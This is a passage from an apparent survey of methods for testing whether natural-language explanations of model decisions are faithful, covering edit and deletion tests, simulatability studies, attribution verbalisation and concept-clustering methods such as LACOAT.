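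They recommend comparing every targeted edit with a harmless paraphrase that changes about the same share of the tokens:

$$\text{excess}_i = d(x_i,\,x_i^{\text{edit}}) - d(x_i,\,x_i^{\text{paraphrase}})$$

where *d* measures how far apart the model's outputs on two texts are. When they applied this kind of comparison to an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style on medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about six.

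Gender may still have mattered even if both kinds of edit change answers at the same rate. The two kinds may affect different questions, and an influence that always pushes in the same direction differs from random instability even if it changes no more answers. Yang and colleagues therefore also test direction, and they found a clear gender bias when a model sorted short biographies by occupation. For a summary of a single decision, it makes sense to compare the edit's effect with the effects of several paraphrases of the same input. If harmless rewording of the film review moves the probability by 0.05, we can't conclude anything about the plot from an effect of 0.02, but an effect of −0.87 still suggests that the acting mattered.

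### Deleting or keeping only the named words

When an explanation consists of words from the input, a program can simply remove them. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, attribute the two standard measures to DeYoung and colleagues. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's performance falls without the important words, and sufficiency measures how much it falls when only those words remain. For a single decision we can write them as

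$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p(\hat{y}\mid x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p(\hat{y}\mid r)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's original label and *r* is the set of named words. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency. If deleting "but", "acting" and "superb" reduces the probability of "positive" from 0.91 to 0.30, comprehensiveness is 0.61. If those three words alone give 0.88, sufficiency is 0.03.

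The result depends on how many words the program removes. Atanasova and colleagues therefore masked from 0% to 100% of the words in steps of 10% when they compared attribution methods, starting with the highest-scoring words, and summarised the model's performance over the whole range. They used random scores as a baseline.

The usual objection to these tests is that they create unnatural inputs. Without the three words, the film review reads "The plot is thin, the is", which is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The classifier's probability may fall because the sentence is broken rather than because the missing words drove the decision. Atanasova and colleagues also cite findings that models can remain confident when only a few words are left and the text makes no sense to people, so high confidence on a fragment does not show that the fragment was the reason for the original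 decision.

One remedy, called ROAR, masks the supposedly important words and retrains the model on the masked texts, so that gaps are no longer unfamiliar. But retraining produces a different model, which may have learned to rely on other words. For models that follow instructions, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) instead uses a prompt that warns the model that the text may contain redacted words and lets it answer "unknown". This makes gaps less surprising, but the results then depend partly on how readily the model answers "unknown".

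Textual summaries are also difficult to test because they often use words that are not in the input. If a summary says "The reviewer sounds enthusiastic", a program may have no matching words to delete. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues deal with this by building a new input from the explanation that keeps only the stated reasons. In one example, a model had to decide whether a sentence about people talking outside a building implied that they were having a chat before going to work. It answered no, explaining that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. When the researchers gave it just "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it decided that the first did imply the second.

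They could build such inputs for only 39% to 45% of the sentence pairs, because the method relies on explanations that follow fixed patterns. They report that the model's answer changed for roughly 17% to 24% of those pairs. On a second task, choosing which of two sentences violates common sense, they could build an input every time, and the answer changed in 23% to 40% of cases. The new inputs are much shorter and plainer than the originals, which may account for some of the changes.

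### Comparing implied effects with measured effects

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) edit questions to check models' explanations of their own answers. In their first example, GPT-3.5 had to choose the better-qualified of two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. In 100 trials it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, up from 26%. The model's explanations cited the candidates' skills, traits and ages, but never their gender.

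To do this systematically, a second model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question and writes versions that replace or remove each one. The target model answers every version 50 times. The researchers define the causal effect of a concept *C* as

$$\text{CE}(x,C) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{c' \in V} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y\mid x_{c\to c'})\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\big)$$

where *V* contains the alternative values of the concept and *Y* is the answer. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. In the film example it is about 2.15 for the acting and 0.003 for the plot. Unlike a simple difference, it does not show which label gained.

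The explanation-implied effect (EE) is the proportion of explanations, across the original and edited questions, that present the concept as having influenced the answer. GPT-4o also judges which explanations do this. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two effects over all the concepts in a question. It is high if the explanations mention influential concepts often and unimportant ones rarely.

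A question may contain only three or four concepts, so a correlation computed from it alone would be unreliable. Matton and colleagues therefore fit a statistical model to the whole dataset, which lets each question borrow information from the others. They tested three models on 30 questions about social bias and 30 medical exam questions. The bias questions ask for a judgment about two people without giving enough evidence for one. The table gives the average scores with 90% credible intervals, the ranges that should contain the true value with 90% probability:

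| Target model | Social bias | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

Matton and colleagues emphasise that the oldest model, GPT-3.5, got the highest scores, but the intervals overlap so much that this ranking could easily be wrong. The individual questions are more informative. In one, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature, and the question is which of them is generally incompetent.

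| Concept | GPT-3.5: CE / EE | GPT-4o: CE / EE | Claude: CE / EE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 0.55 |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 / 0.02 | 0.64 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.10 |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

All three models nearly always answered "undetermined". GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had almost no effect on its answers, and never cited their wealth, which had a large effect. When the edit removed the information about their wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who asked for help. Matton and colleagues infer that the mention of rich and poor had triggered safety training that discourages such judgments, while the explanations attributed the answer to the question's ambiguity. This is plausible, but an edit that removes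 wealth must also distinguish the two men in some other way, so it changes more than one thing.

Swapping the men's wealth showed that GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to choose the man who asked for help when he was the rich one. Its explanations never mentioned this either. So although GPT-3.5 scored higher on faithfulness, it has a bias that may be more harmful than GPT-4o's unexplained caution.

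Claude's score on this question means very little. All three of its measured effects round to 0.03, so there is almost no variation to correlate, and the interval runs from −0.18 to 1.00. The 0.45 probably reflects Claude's other questions more than this one.

For the medical questions, the researchers only removed concepts, because small changes to clinical values are hard to interpret. One patient was a 19-year-old with signs of anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment (0.32), but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. They almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, which had smaller effects (0.07 and 0.10).

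The definition of the causal effect does not subtract the effect of harmless rewording, so the objection by Yang and colleagues applies. Rewording affects the score less here than in a simple count of changed answers, because adding the same amount to every effect leaves a correlation unchanged. It would still distort the score if some concepts required much heavier rewriting than others. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o occasionally makes mistakes and that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, because changing one concept at a time may then miss its influence.

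### Inserting words and looking for them in the explanation

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues also devised a test that edits the input first and then checks the explanation. A small language model tries inserting a few words at different places in the input until the target model's answer changes. If the explanation of the new answer mentions none of the inserted words, it counts as unfaithful. In one case the target model had to compare a description of a man in a black suit with the sentence "A tall person in a suit". Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed its answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention "blue".

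They tested four ways of combining answers and explanations in T5-Base models on three tasks. Using both learned and random insertions, they found unfaithful explanations for 31% to 37% of the sentence pairs, 49% to 59% of the commonsense questions and 43% to 52% of the items that asked which sentence violates common sense. Each figure is the product of how often an insertion changed the answer and how often the explanation then omitted the inserted words, so it does not estimate how often explanations are unfaithful. For the highest figure, these rates were 67.45% and 87.54%, which gives 59%. A longer search would change more answers and so raise the figure. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the same test with 20 insertions per input, written by GPT so that they read naturally.

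An inserted word may also change the decision indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the text. An explanation that mentions that part instead of the inserted word might then be correct. Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare but did not investigate it. Matton and colleagues point out that the test examines the explanation of the edited input, which may be unfaithful even if the explanation of the original input was accurate. An explanation could also pass by repeating the whole input. Hint tests, which plant a suggested answer in the prompt and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it, use similar logic.

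### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another without examining the computation that produced them. A model's answer and explanation could agree even if separate internal processes produced them. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that consistency between outputs is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, and that researchers should call these methods self-consistency tests.

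"On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations" runs several tests on the same 11 models and five tasks and finds that their results differ. It also introduces CC-SHAP, a measure that needs no edited inputs. CC-SHAP computes how much each input token contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. The paper presents it as a small step towards examining the model's internals but still classifies it as a measure of self-consistency, because the same words can influence two outputs in different ways.

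*RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason before answering, defines faithfulness by what the model writes, while acknowledging that this text need not match the model's computation. A model is faithful on an input if its reasoning, explanation and answer take a consistent position and if substituting different reasoning changes the output. Researchers can measure this, but redefining faithfulness avoids the objection that the text may not match the computation.

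How much the objection matters depends on what a summary claims. If a summary states that gender had no influence, but swapping the genders reliably changes the answer by more than a paraphrase does, the summary is false regardless of what happened inside the model. Its claim is about how the output depends on the input, and the edit tests that dependence. The test works the same way whether the model, a person or a separate program wrote the summary, so "self-consistency" is a poor name for what it measures. Passing the test is weaker evidence that a summary is true than failing is that it's false, because the edits may have missed another factor that influenced the answer.

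The objection is much stronger against summaries that describe a process, such as "the model weighed the plot against the acting". Edits can refute this summary if they show that the opinion of the plot has no effect on the label. But if both opinions affect the label, edits alone cannot distinguish weighing from other computations with the same outputs. Testing that part of the claim requires changing the model's internal state, such as by removing concepts found by the method LACOAT or steering the model with an edited description of an activation.

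## How fine the description should be: words, sentences and fluent prose

An edit test changes a specific unit, which may be a word, a sentence or a concept such as the opinion of the acting. A summary's grain is the size of the unit it refers to. For example, "The model relied on the word 'superb'" has a finer grain than "The model relied on the sentence about the acting". A summary can also refer to concepts found in the model's activations instead of pieces of the input.

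People also call a summary fine-grained when its claim is specific, which is different from referring to small units of text. "The model went by the opinion after 'but'" refers to a whole clause, yet it is specific enough to imply a label for any review with two opposed clauses. "The word 'superb' mattered" refers to a single word, but a reader can't predict from it what would happen if that word came before "but".

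Specific claims can also mislead. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes an attempt to train models to explain their unusual behaviour and mistakes. Before training, the explanations didn't help any of five simulators predict what the model would do on changed inputs. After training, they helped the weak simulators but misled the strong ones. The trained models' confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour were often wrong.

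### Scoring the input by perturbing it

Summaries that name words or sentences usually start from attribution scores. One way to compute these scores is perturbation, which means altering parts of the input and measuring how much the output changes. The comprehensiveness test checks an explanation in much the same way, by deleting words.

A classifier's output is already a number, but a model that writes its answer produces text. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, introduced a procedure called MExGen for this case. It divides the input into units, such as sentences or words, replaces some of them with a mask or other text, and runs the target model on each altered input. It then turns each result into a number. If the model's probabilities are available, this number can be the average log probability of the original answer:

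$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\,x)$$

Here $y_1,\dots,y_\ell$ are the tokens of the original answer and $x$ is the altered input. If a developer can see only the model's text, $S$ can instead measure how similar the new answer is to the original.

The simplest score for a unit $s$ is the fall in $S$ when that unit alone is missing, a method called leave-one-out:

$$\xi_s = S(x) - S(x^{(s)})$$

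where $x$ is now the original input and $x^{(s)}$ is the same input without unit $s$. This can go badly wrong when two words do the same job. Suppose a classifier gives "A brilliant, dazzling film" a 0.91 probability of being positive. Masking either adjective lowers the probability to 0.90, but masking both lowers it to 0.30. Leave-one-out gives each adjective a score of log 0.91 − log 0.90, or about 0.01, so both look irrelevant.

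A method called L-SHAP also measures the effect of removing a unit after some of its neighbours have gone:

$$\xi_s = \sum_{A}\frac{S(x^{(A)}) - S(x^{(A\cup\{s\})})}{Z_{|A|}}$$

$A$ is a small set of units near $s$, and $Z_{|A|}$ is the number of such sets of the same size. For "brilliant", the sum now includes the effect of masking it when "dazzling" is already missing, which is log 0.90 − log 0.30, or about 1.10. Looking only at neighbours keeps the number of model runs roughly proportional to the number of units, but the method can miss interactions between distant words.

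Scoring every word of a long passage takes a lot of computation, so MExGen can score the sentences first and divide only the most important ones into phrases or words. Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked 88 machine-learning practitioners whether they preferred scores for sentences alone or for a mix of sentences, phrases and words, and found no significant preference for either.

### From scores to sentences

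Turning attribution scores into text is called verbalisation. A program can insert the highest-scoring words into a fixed template, or a language model can write prose from the scores. In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) compared both approaches with heat maps, using BERT classifiers for film reviews and news articles. Their scores came from the classifiers' gradients rather than perturbation. For the prose version, they gave GPT-3.5 each text with a score in brackets after every word and asked it to explain the classification briefly.

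Ten people then predicted the classifier's labels from the texts and explanations. They rated GPT-3.5's prose most helpful, at 5.8 out of 7 for film reviews against 4.5 for templates. It also led to more accurate predictions for film reviews (94.1% against 87.5%), but slightly less accurate ones for news (77.6% against 79.5%).

GPT-3.5's prose did not always match the scores it was supposed to describe. In one explanation, it changed "good premise" to "bad premise". It misinterpreted negative scores in more than a quarter of the film reviews, often because it confused them with negative sentiment. For 90% of the news articles, it added associations between the words and the topic. These associations may be sensible, but they are not in the scores.

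Feldhus and colleagues also trained the language model T5 to predict the classifier's labels. On news articles, T5 was right 92.6% of the time with the article alone, 94.1% with the template text added and 70.0% with GPT-3.5's prose added. On film reviews, its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 94.9% with the template text and to 81.3% with the prose. The researchers had removed words that named the label from GPT-3.5's texts, so the gaps may have confused T5. But the result still shows that people's ratings are a poor guide to whether prose preserves the scores.

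A template avoids this kind of error because it only copies words. It can't correct mistakes in the scores, so a text that reports the scores perfectly may still be unfaithful to the model.

### Six explanations of the same answer

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, by Hong and Roth, compares verbalised scores with models' own rationales. It uses SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Each answer is either a phrase from the passage or "NA" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. Hong and Roth made 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single passage, and had three target models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) answer them.

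For each answer to the first question, MExGen scored the passage's sentences with L-SHAP and then scored the words in the highest-scoring sentence. The simulator, GPT-5-mini, predicted the target model's answer to the second question, first without an explanation of the first answer and then with one.

One question asks who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805, and the answer is Arthur Woolf. The sentence template quotes the whole sentence that most influenced the answer, while the token template gives only the word "Arthur". A mixed template includes both. For another version, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the evidence as one fluent sentence. The target models also wrote their own rationales, either after answering or as a chain of thought before answering.

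The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to exact match, the share of predictions that were the same as the target model's answer:

| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Token template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Mixed template | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Rewritten prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Rationale after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
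| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The token template's failure is less informative than it looks. When a model copies its answer from a passage, the most influential word will often be part of that answer, which the simulator already has, so naming the word adds nothing. This is true of "Arthur", and of another example where the top token is "pseudo" and the answer is "pseudo-sciences". But in the film review, "superb" is not the label, so learning that it mattered could help.

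The sentence template has the opposite advantage, because it may show the simulator part of a passage it hasn't seen. Hong and Roth list the passage among the simulator's inputs when they describe the method, but the prompts they print contain only the two questions, the first answer and the explanation. If those prompts are complete, any quotation from the passage could help the simulator answer the second question.

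Hong and Roth partly address this by quoting random sentences instead. For Llama, quoting a random sentence added 4.5 points, while quoting the one MExGen chose added 16.9, so the choice of sentence clearly matters. But a sentence that matters for the first question is also more likely to be relevant to the second, especially because SQuAD's unanswerable questions are written to resemble answerable ones. A stricter comparison would quote the sentence that contains the correct answer, chosen without using the model. If that sentence helped just as much, the attribution scores would have added nothing.

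Another of their experiments somewhat supports this worry. They trained a smaller model to imitate each target model's answers, both with and without the explanations as additional training data. This student did have the passage during testing, and training on the sentence templates changed its exact match by between −1.0 and +0.2 points. This isn't conclusive, because learning from explanations is a different task from reading one, but we would expect this result if the sentences had mainly been making up for a missing passage.

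### What the rewriter left out

Hong and Roth conclude that fluency does not guarantee simulatability, because rewritten prose produced small gains and the sentence template produced much larger ones. However, the rewriter received both the important sentence and the important word, so the mixed template is the fairer comparison. Rewritten prose gained about six or seven points less than the mixed template.

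Rewriting also changed the content. According to the original sentence, Arthur Woolf invented a way to reduce the heating and cooling in an engine in 1804 and patented his compound engine in 1805. The rewritten version kept the patent but dropped the earlier invention and its date. A simulator predicting the answer to a question about 1804 would find the relevant fact only in the template. To isolate the effect of fluency, the rewriter would have to keep every fact in the sentence.

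The mixed template contains everything in the sentence template plus one word, yet its gain for Llama was only about half as large. An ideal simulator could ignore the extra word, so the drop probably reflects how GPT-5-mini responds to the wording. When Hong and Roth used DeepSeek-R1 as the simulator instead, both templates gained 3.9 points. Sentences still beat tokens, but their advantage shrank from about 17 points to 4. Chain of thought kept much more of its gain, at 17.9 points.

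### One model's reasoning, another model's answers

To find out how much of the gain from a chain of thought is specific to the model that wrote it, Hong and Roth gave the simulator one model's chain of thought and had it predict another model's answers. The gains in exact match were:

| Chain of thought written by | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
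| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

When the simulator predicts Llama, Llama's own reasoning adds 24.0 points, Qwen's adds 22.8 and Mistral's adds 19.0. Across all three target models, a model's own reasoning adds 21.5 points on average and another model's adds 19.6, so about nine-tenths of the gain is available from a model that took no part in the decision. These comparisons keep the target the same. Comparing across targets exaggerates the part of the gain that is specific to Llama. Llama's reasoning adds only 18.2 points on average when the simulator predicts the other two models, but this is partly because gains for Mistral are lower whichever model wrote the reasoning.

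One example shows how this can happen. The second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini predicted "1890". According to the chain of thought for the first question, the passage doesn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263. With this information, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted "NA". Any model that had read the passage carefully could have supplied the same fact.

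*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found a similarly small advantage for models explaining themselves, though on very different tasks, such as predicting heart disease from a patient's description. The study replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. It measured normalised gain, the improvement in accuracy as a share of the largest improvement possible. The gain ranged from 30.2% to 35.9% across families with models' own explanations, and was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points lower with the substitutes. The difference is statistically clear, but it accounts for a small part of the gain.

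The rest of the benefit may still reflect how the target model decides. For example, two models may both search a passage for a matching name and answer "NA" when they don't find it, so a true account of one would also be true of the other. The transfer tests measure only the information in an explanation that another model could not have supplied, so they may greatly underestimate how much of the explanation is faithful.

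### When a sentence is the wrong unit

For questions about a passage, Hong and Roth's results support quoting a whole influential sentence rather than naming one word from it, at least when the aim is to help a simulator. They don't show that the sentence describes more accurately what drove the answer. A sentence can get a high score because of a few words in it, and the rest may help the simulator only by answering some other question. In the Arthur Woolf example, the clause about the 1804 invention may have had no effect on the model's answer about the patent. Naming only the influential words may then be more precise but less useful for prediction.

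How fine the description should be also depends on the task. The review "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" is a single sentence, so a sentence template would repeat the whole review to a simulator that had already read it. A useful explanation of that decision has to refer to something smaller than the sentence or describe how its parts combine. SQuAD can't show which would work better, because its answers are phrases copied from a passage rather than judgments about a whole text.

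The large advantage of chain of thought may not carry over to other tasks either. Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* used StrategyQA, where the models answered from general knowledge. Explanations written after the answer raised a weaker simulator's accuracy by 31.5 percentage points on average, and chains of thought raised it by 30.2. With a stronger simulator, the gains were 15.6 and 14.9 points. The models had no passage to quote, which may be why chains of thought helped the simulators no more than explanations written after the answer.

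## Sentences built from a model's internal features

Some drivers of a decision aren't in the input text, such as the Texas feature behind the answer to the question about Dallas, so quoting the input can't capture them. To describe such a driver, researchers find the internal units that mattered for the decision, give each one a name that people understand, and put the names into a sentence. The summary can be wrong because the units didn't matter, the names don't fit them, or the sentence adds something that isn't in the analysis.

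### Naming filters from bird captions

Guo, Anderson and colleagues (2019) introduced the task under that name in *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization*, using photographs of birds rather than text. The model they set out to explain was ResNet-50, an image classifier they had trained to recognise bird species. Its last stage before classification contains filters, each of which scans the photograph and responds strongly wherever it finds the pattern it has learned. The network has no labels for these patterns.

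Guo and colleagues borrowed names from captions that people had written for the photographs. A program extracted 9,649 combinations of an adjective and a noun, such as "red eye", which they call attributes. They then estimated the probability that an attribute *t* represents a filter *f*:

$$p(t\mid f)\;\propto\;p(t)\sum_{x\,:\,t\in x} r_f(x)$$

The sum covers every photograph *x* whose captions contain the attribute, and $r_f(x)$ is the filter's normalised response to that photograph. The factor $p(t)$ favours distinctive attributes, so "orange beak" counts for more than "small bird".

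Suppose a filter responds at 0.9 to a bird with a red crown and a white breast, at 0.8 to one with a red crown and a long tail, and at 0.1 to one with a white breast and a long tail. Adding the responses for each attribute gives 1.7 for "red crown", 1.0 for "white breast" and 0.9 for "long tail", so if the attributes are equally distinctive, "red crown" is the best name for the filter.

For each photograph, the method credits every attribute in the captions equally, even if the filter responded only to the bird's head. Guo and colleagues rely on the large number of photographs to correct this. But if red crowns and white breasts nearly always occur together, more photographs won't show which one the filter detects.

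To explain one decision, the method combines the names of all the filters, weighted by how much each filter supported the chosen species *m*:

$$\text{score}(t)=\sum_k p(t\mid f_k)\,\sigma\big(a_k\,w_{m,k}\big)$$

Here $a_k$ is filter *k*'s overall response to the photograph, $w_{m,k}$ is the network's weight from that filter to the species, and σ normalises the products. The five highest-scoring attributes fill a template of the form "This is a … because it has …". For an eared grebe, they were a black crown, a long neck, a black head, a red eye and a white throat. Guo and colleagues chose a template because generating the sentences with a second network would have added more uncertainty.

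### Checking the names

One test measured how well the method locates an attribute in a photograph. The method overlays the filters' response maps, weighting each by $p(t\mid f)$, and picks the point with the strongest combined response. The point counts as correct if its distance from the body part that annotators marked is within a set fraction of the bird's size. With that fraction set to 0.2, the method located 38.7% of attributes correctly, compared with 28.1% when every filter had the same weight and 12.6% when points were chosen at random. The names therefore contain information about the filters, though much of the success comes from the filters' general tendency to respond to the bird.

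This check doesn't use the class weights $w_{m,k}$, so it can only show whether the names fit the filters. Replacing the weights with random numbers would leave the network unable to recognise birds, but the method would locate attributes just as well as before.

Guo and colleagues also compared the explanations with the human captions using BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases two texts share. Explanations scored 0.415 when the network had identified the species correctly and 0.381 when it had not. In a third check, they searched for photographs by attribute and retrieved 30.9% of the photographs whose captions mentioned that attribute. Both checks compare the explanation with what people saw in the photograph, and people mention many features that the network may not have used.

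BLEU can penalise a faithful explanation. The network once mistook a seaside sparrow for a blue grosbeak, and the explanation cited a blue head and a blue crown. Guo and colleagues think the poor image quality had activated the filters for these features. If so, the features belonged in the explanation, even though they would not appear in a caption of a sparrow.

The choice of filters has better support than these checks provide. Only one layer separates the filters from the species scores, and it multiplies each response by its weight and adds up the results, so the product $a_k w_{m,k}$ is exactly the filter's contribution to the score. But testing the sentence's claim that the bird's red eye mattered would require changing the colour of the eye and running the network again. Guo and colleagues report no such test.

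### Clustering activations into concepts

Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, apply the same approach to text with a method called LACOAT. A word can play several roles, as "Trump" can be a verb, a family name or part of the name of a tower, and a score for the word doesn't show which of these the model used. A word's activation depends on its context, so they look for groups of similar activations, which they call latent concepts.

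To find these groups, they run the training texts through the target model and collect the activations at one layer. They ignore words that occur fewer than five times and sample up to 20 occurrences of each of the others. Every activation begins as its own cluster, and the program repeatedly merges two clusters until 400 or 600 remain, depending on the task. At each step it chooses the pair whose merger increases the spread within clusters the least. For clusters *A* and *B* with averages $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the increase is

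$$\frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2$$

To explain a new decision, LACOAT computes attribution scores from the model's gradients and keeps the highest-scoring tokens that together account for half of the total. A small classifier then assigns the activation of each of these tokens to a cluster, and ChatGPT describes what the input and the contents of the cluster have in common.

Yu and colleagues applied LACOAT to four tasks: labelling words by part of speech, detecting toxic comments, classifying film reviews by sentiment, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The target models were BERT, the related encoders RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

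The concepts depend heavily on the layer. In one film review, the most important word at RoBERTa's input layer belonged to a cluster of comparative and superlative adjectives, both favourable and unfavourable. In the middle layers, the cluster contained mostly negative adjectives and adverbs. At the last layer, the most important token was a special one that encoders add to every input, and they use its activation to choose the label. Its cluster contained the same token from other reviews, so the concept was a group of whole sentences. Yu and colleagues found the last layer the most informative and based their main evaluation on it.

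However, the concepts from the last layer also come closest to repeating the label. In an earlier version of their paper, Yu and colleagues counted the clusters in which more than 90% of the tokens come from reviews with the same label. For RoBERTa, these made up 45 of the 400 clusters at the input layer and 380 of the 400 at the last. A concept from the last layer may therefore tell a reader little more than that the model treated this review like other positive reviews.

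Assigning activations to clusters also introduces errors. On activations not seen in training, the small classifier picked the right cluster 68% of the time for BERT's last layer on the sentiment task. The right cluster was among its top five choices 94% of the time, so its mistakes usually involve similar clusters. But a similar cluster may have the same sentiment and a different subject, so a sentence about praise for the actors could come from reviews that the model had grouped elsewhere.

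### What people and ablation tests found

Four annotators judged LACOAT's explanations of 50 decisions. For the two questions about help, the researchers averaged the annotators' ratings, and for the other two they took the majority answer. The table shows how many explanations came out favourably:

| Question | Correct predictions (28) | Wrong predictions (22) | All (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the concept help you understand the prediction? | 27 | 17 | 44 |
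| Does the written text help? | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| Does the text describe the concept accurately? | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Is the text relevant to the task? | 17 | 6 | 23 |

People found the raw clusters much more helpful than the prose meant to make them easier to understand. The prose described the concept accurately in fewer than half of the cases. Yu and colleagues explain that when a prediction was wrong, ChatGPT mostly reported finding no relationship, and that most annotators considered this a hindrance. In their results, however, the average rating was neutral for 19 of the 22 wrong predictions and unfavourable for only two.

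In a separate comparison, annotators rated LACOAT at least as useful as two other methods for 89% of the samples. However, they saw LACOAT's explanations for three layers and each competitor's for only one. Both studies measure how useful an explanation seems to people, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

Yu and colleagues tested faithfulness by ablation, which means removing something from the model and observing the effect. They averaged the activations in the most important cluster, subtracted this average from the special token's activation at the last layer, and had RoBERTa predict the label again. For comparison, they subtracted random vectors of the same length.

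| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Labels changed | Labels changed by random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Toxicity | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The very large difference from random vectors is weaker evidence than it looks. At the last layer, the cluster consists largely of activations similar to the one being tested, so subtracting their average may remove almost everything the classifier needs, whatever the concept is about. If the classifier then gave every review the same label, and about half of the reviews were positive, about half of the labels would change, which is close to the result for sentiment.

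Random vectors are also a weak baseline, because an activation in RoBERTa has hundreds of dimensions and a random vector will hardly affect the few that separate positive from negative. A better comparison would subtract the average of a different cluster with the same label. If this changed just as many predictions, the test would show only that the label information matters, and would give no reason to prefer the description "praise for the actors" to "praise for the plot".

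When *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) used LACOAT as a baseline, it replaced the subtraction with a more targeted operation called orthogonal projection:

$$h' = h-\frac{h\cdot c}{c\cdot c}\,c$$

Projection removes only the part of the activation *h* that points in the direction of the cluster average *c*. But if *h* and *c* are nearly the same, that part is nearly all of *h*, so projection wouldn't solve the problem at the last layer.

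### A writer that doesn't see the model

The ablation test evaluates the cluster, not ChatGPT's description of it. ChatGPT has no access to the target model. Its prompt contains the input and a list of words or sentences, with instructions to identify the most prominent relation among them. Its explanation of why the activations are close together is therefore a guess based on the text.

In one example from the earlier version by Yu and colleagues, the guess is wrong. The target model labelled "deputy" as a noun in a sentence where it was an adjective. The cluster contained both nouns and adjectives, which suggests that the model did not separate the two properly. ChatGPT wrote that all the words were nouns, which left out the one piece of evidence that could have explained the mistake.

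In another case, the target model labelled a harmless comment with religious terms as toxic. The cluster contained insults, and ChatGPT wrote that the comment and the cluster shared a context of religion and culture. Yu and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate religion with toxicity. They may be right, but ChatGPT had read the comment and could have taken the religious theme from there. A direct test would be to replace the religious terms with neutral ones and check whether the label changes.

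Yu and colleagues hid the target model's prediction from ChatGPT. When they provided it, ChatGPT described how the input and the concept related to the predicted label, even if that label was wrong. Hiding the prediction prevents this, but ChatGPT's text then can't explain how the concept affected the decision.

Suppose the classifier groups the invented film review, "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb", with other reviews that end in praise after a "but", and several of those happen to praise the actors. A language model that summarizes the cluster by its most prominent relation could easily name praise of the acting instead of the order of the clauses. The summary would then be false, even though the cluster was right and would pass an ablation test.

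*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many plausible stories can account for any behaviour, which leaves explanations in natural language especially open to confabulation, meaning specific claims that are false but read like reports. An instruction to find a common relation encourages confabulation, since almost any five sentences have something in common. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) applies the same attribution and clustering steps to models that process computer code.

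### Concepts that add up

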